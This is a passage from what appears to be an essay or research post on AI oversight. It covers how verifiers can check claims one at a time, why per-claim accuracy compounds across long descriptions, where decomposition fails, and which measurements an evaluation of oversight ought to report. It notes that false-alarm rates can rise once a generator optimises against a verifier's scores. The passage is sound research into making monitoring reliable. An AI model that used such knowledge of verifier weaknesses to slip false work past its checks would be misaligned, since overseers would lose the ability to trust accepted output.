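Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence but argue that the checks were badly designed. Asking a model whether a whole answer is correct makes it solve the problem again. A better procedure would split the answer into claims that a simple observation could refute, and ask only for those observations. The check of visible differences in *Verification Mirage* works this way, and it revoked false acceptances about twice as often as correct ones. Debate could do the same if the two sides narrow their dispute to one point the judge can check.

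The generator can also supply evidence for its claims. A model that mentions a dining table could mark where it is, so that the checker has to examine only that part of the picture. The commenters who replied to Wentworth suggested something similar, that an overseer should send back any program that comes without an understandable proof.

Checks on single claims need to be much more accurate than checks on whole descriptions, because each description contains many claims. If a verifier accepts 80% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will accept every claim in a faithful 20-claim description only about 1% of the time. Rejecting any description with a doubtful claim would then reject nearly every faithful description of that length. A verifier that accepts 99% of true claims would pass 82% of them, but reaching that rate by lowering the criterion for accepting a claim would let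 more false claims through.

Some questions are also hard to split into smaller ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of judging a plan to solve climate change, which may depend on complex economic questions whose answers depend in turn on the effects of climate change. And checking every claim in a report doesn't reveal what the report leaves out, such as an approaching car missing from an otherwise faithful description of a street.

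### What an evaluation of oversight should report

A single accuracy figure can't tell an overseer whether to trust accepted work. An evaluation would be far more useful if it reported:

- the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, measured on errors that the overseen system made itself, with planted errors and other models' errors for comparison
- the share of the system's answers that are right in the intended use, and the share of accepted answers that would then be right
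- how the false-alarm rate changes after the system has selected its answers by the verifier's scores or trained on them
- how often several verifiers accept the same error, since their separate error rates don't reveal this
- how the results change as the generator becomes more capable than the verifier
- what evidence and tools the verifier had, how long the check took, and how much good work it rejected

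The correct labels have to come from a source more reliable than the verifier, such as people with enough time, formal proofs or real-world outcomes. Getting enough labels takes more work as systems improve. If a verifier accepts none of $n$ independent errors, the upper 95% limit on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 errors even when the verifier catches every one. In Saito and colleagues' data, 6.5% of GPT-5's caption sentences contained an error, and at that rate people would have to check about 4,600 sentences to find 300 errors.
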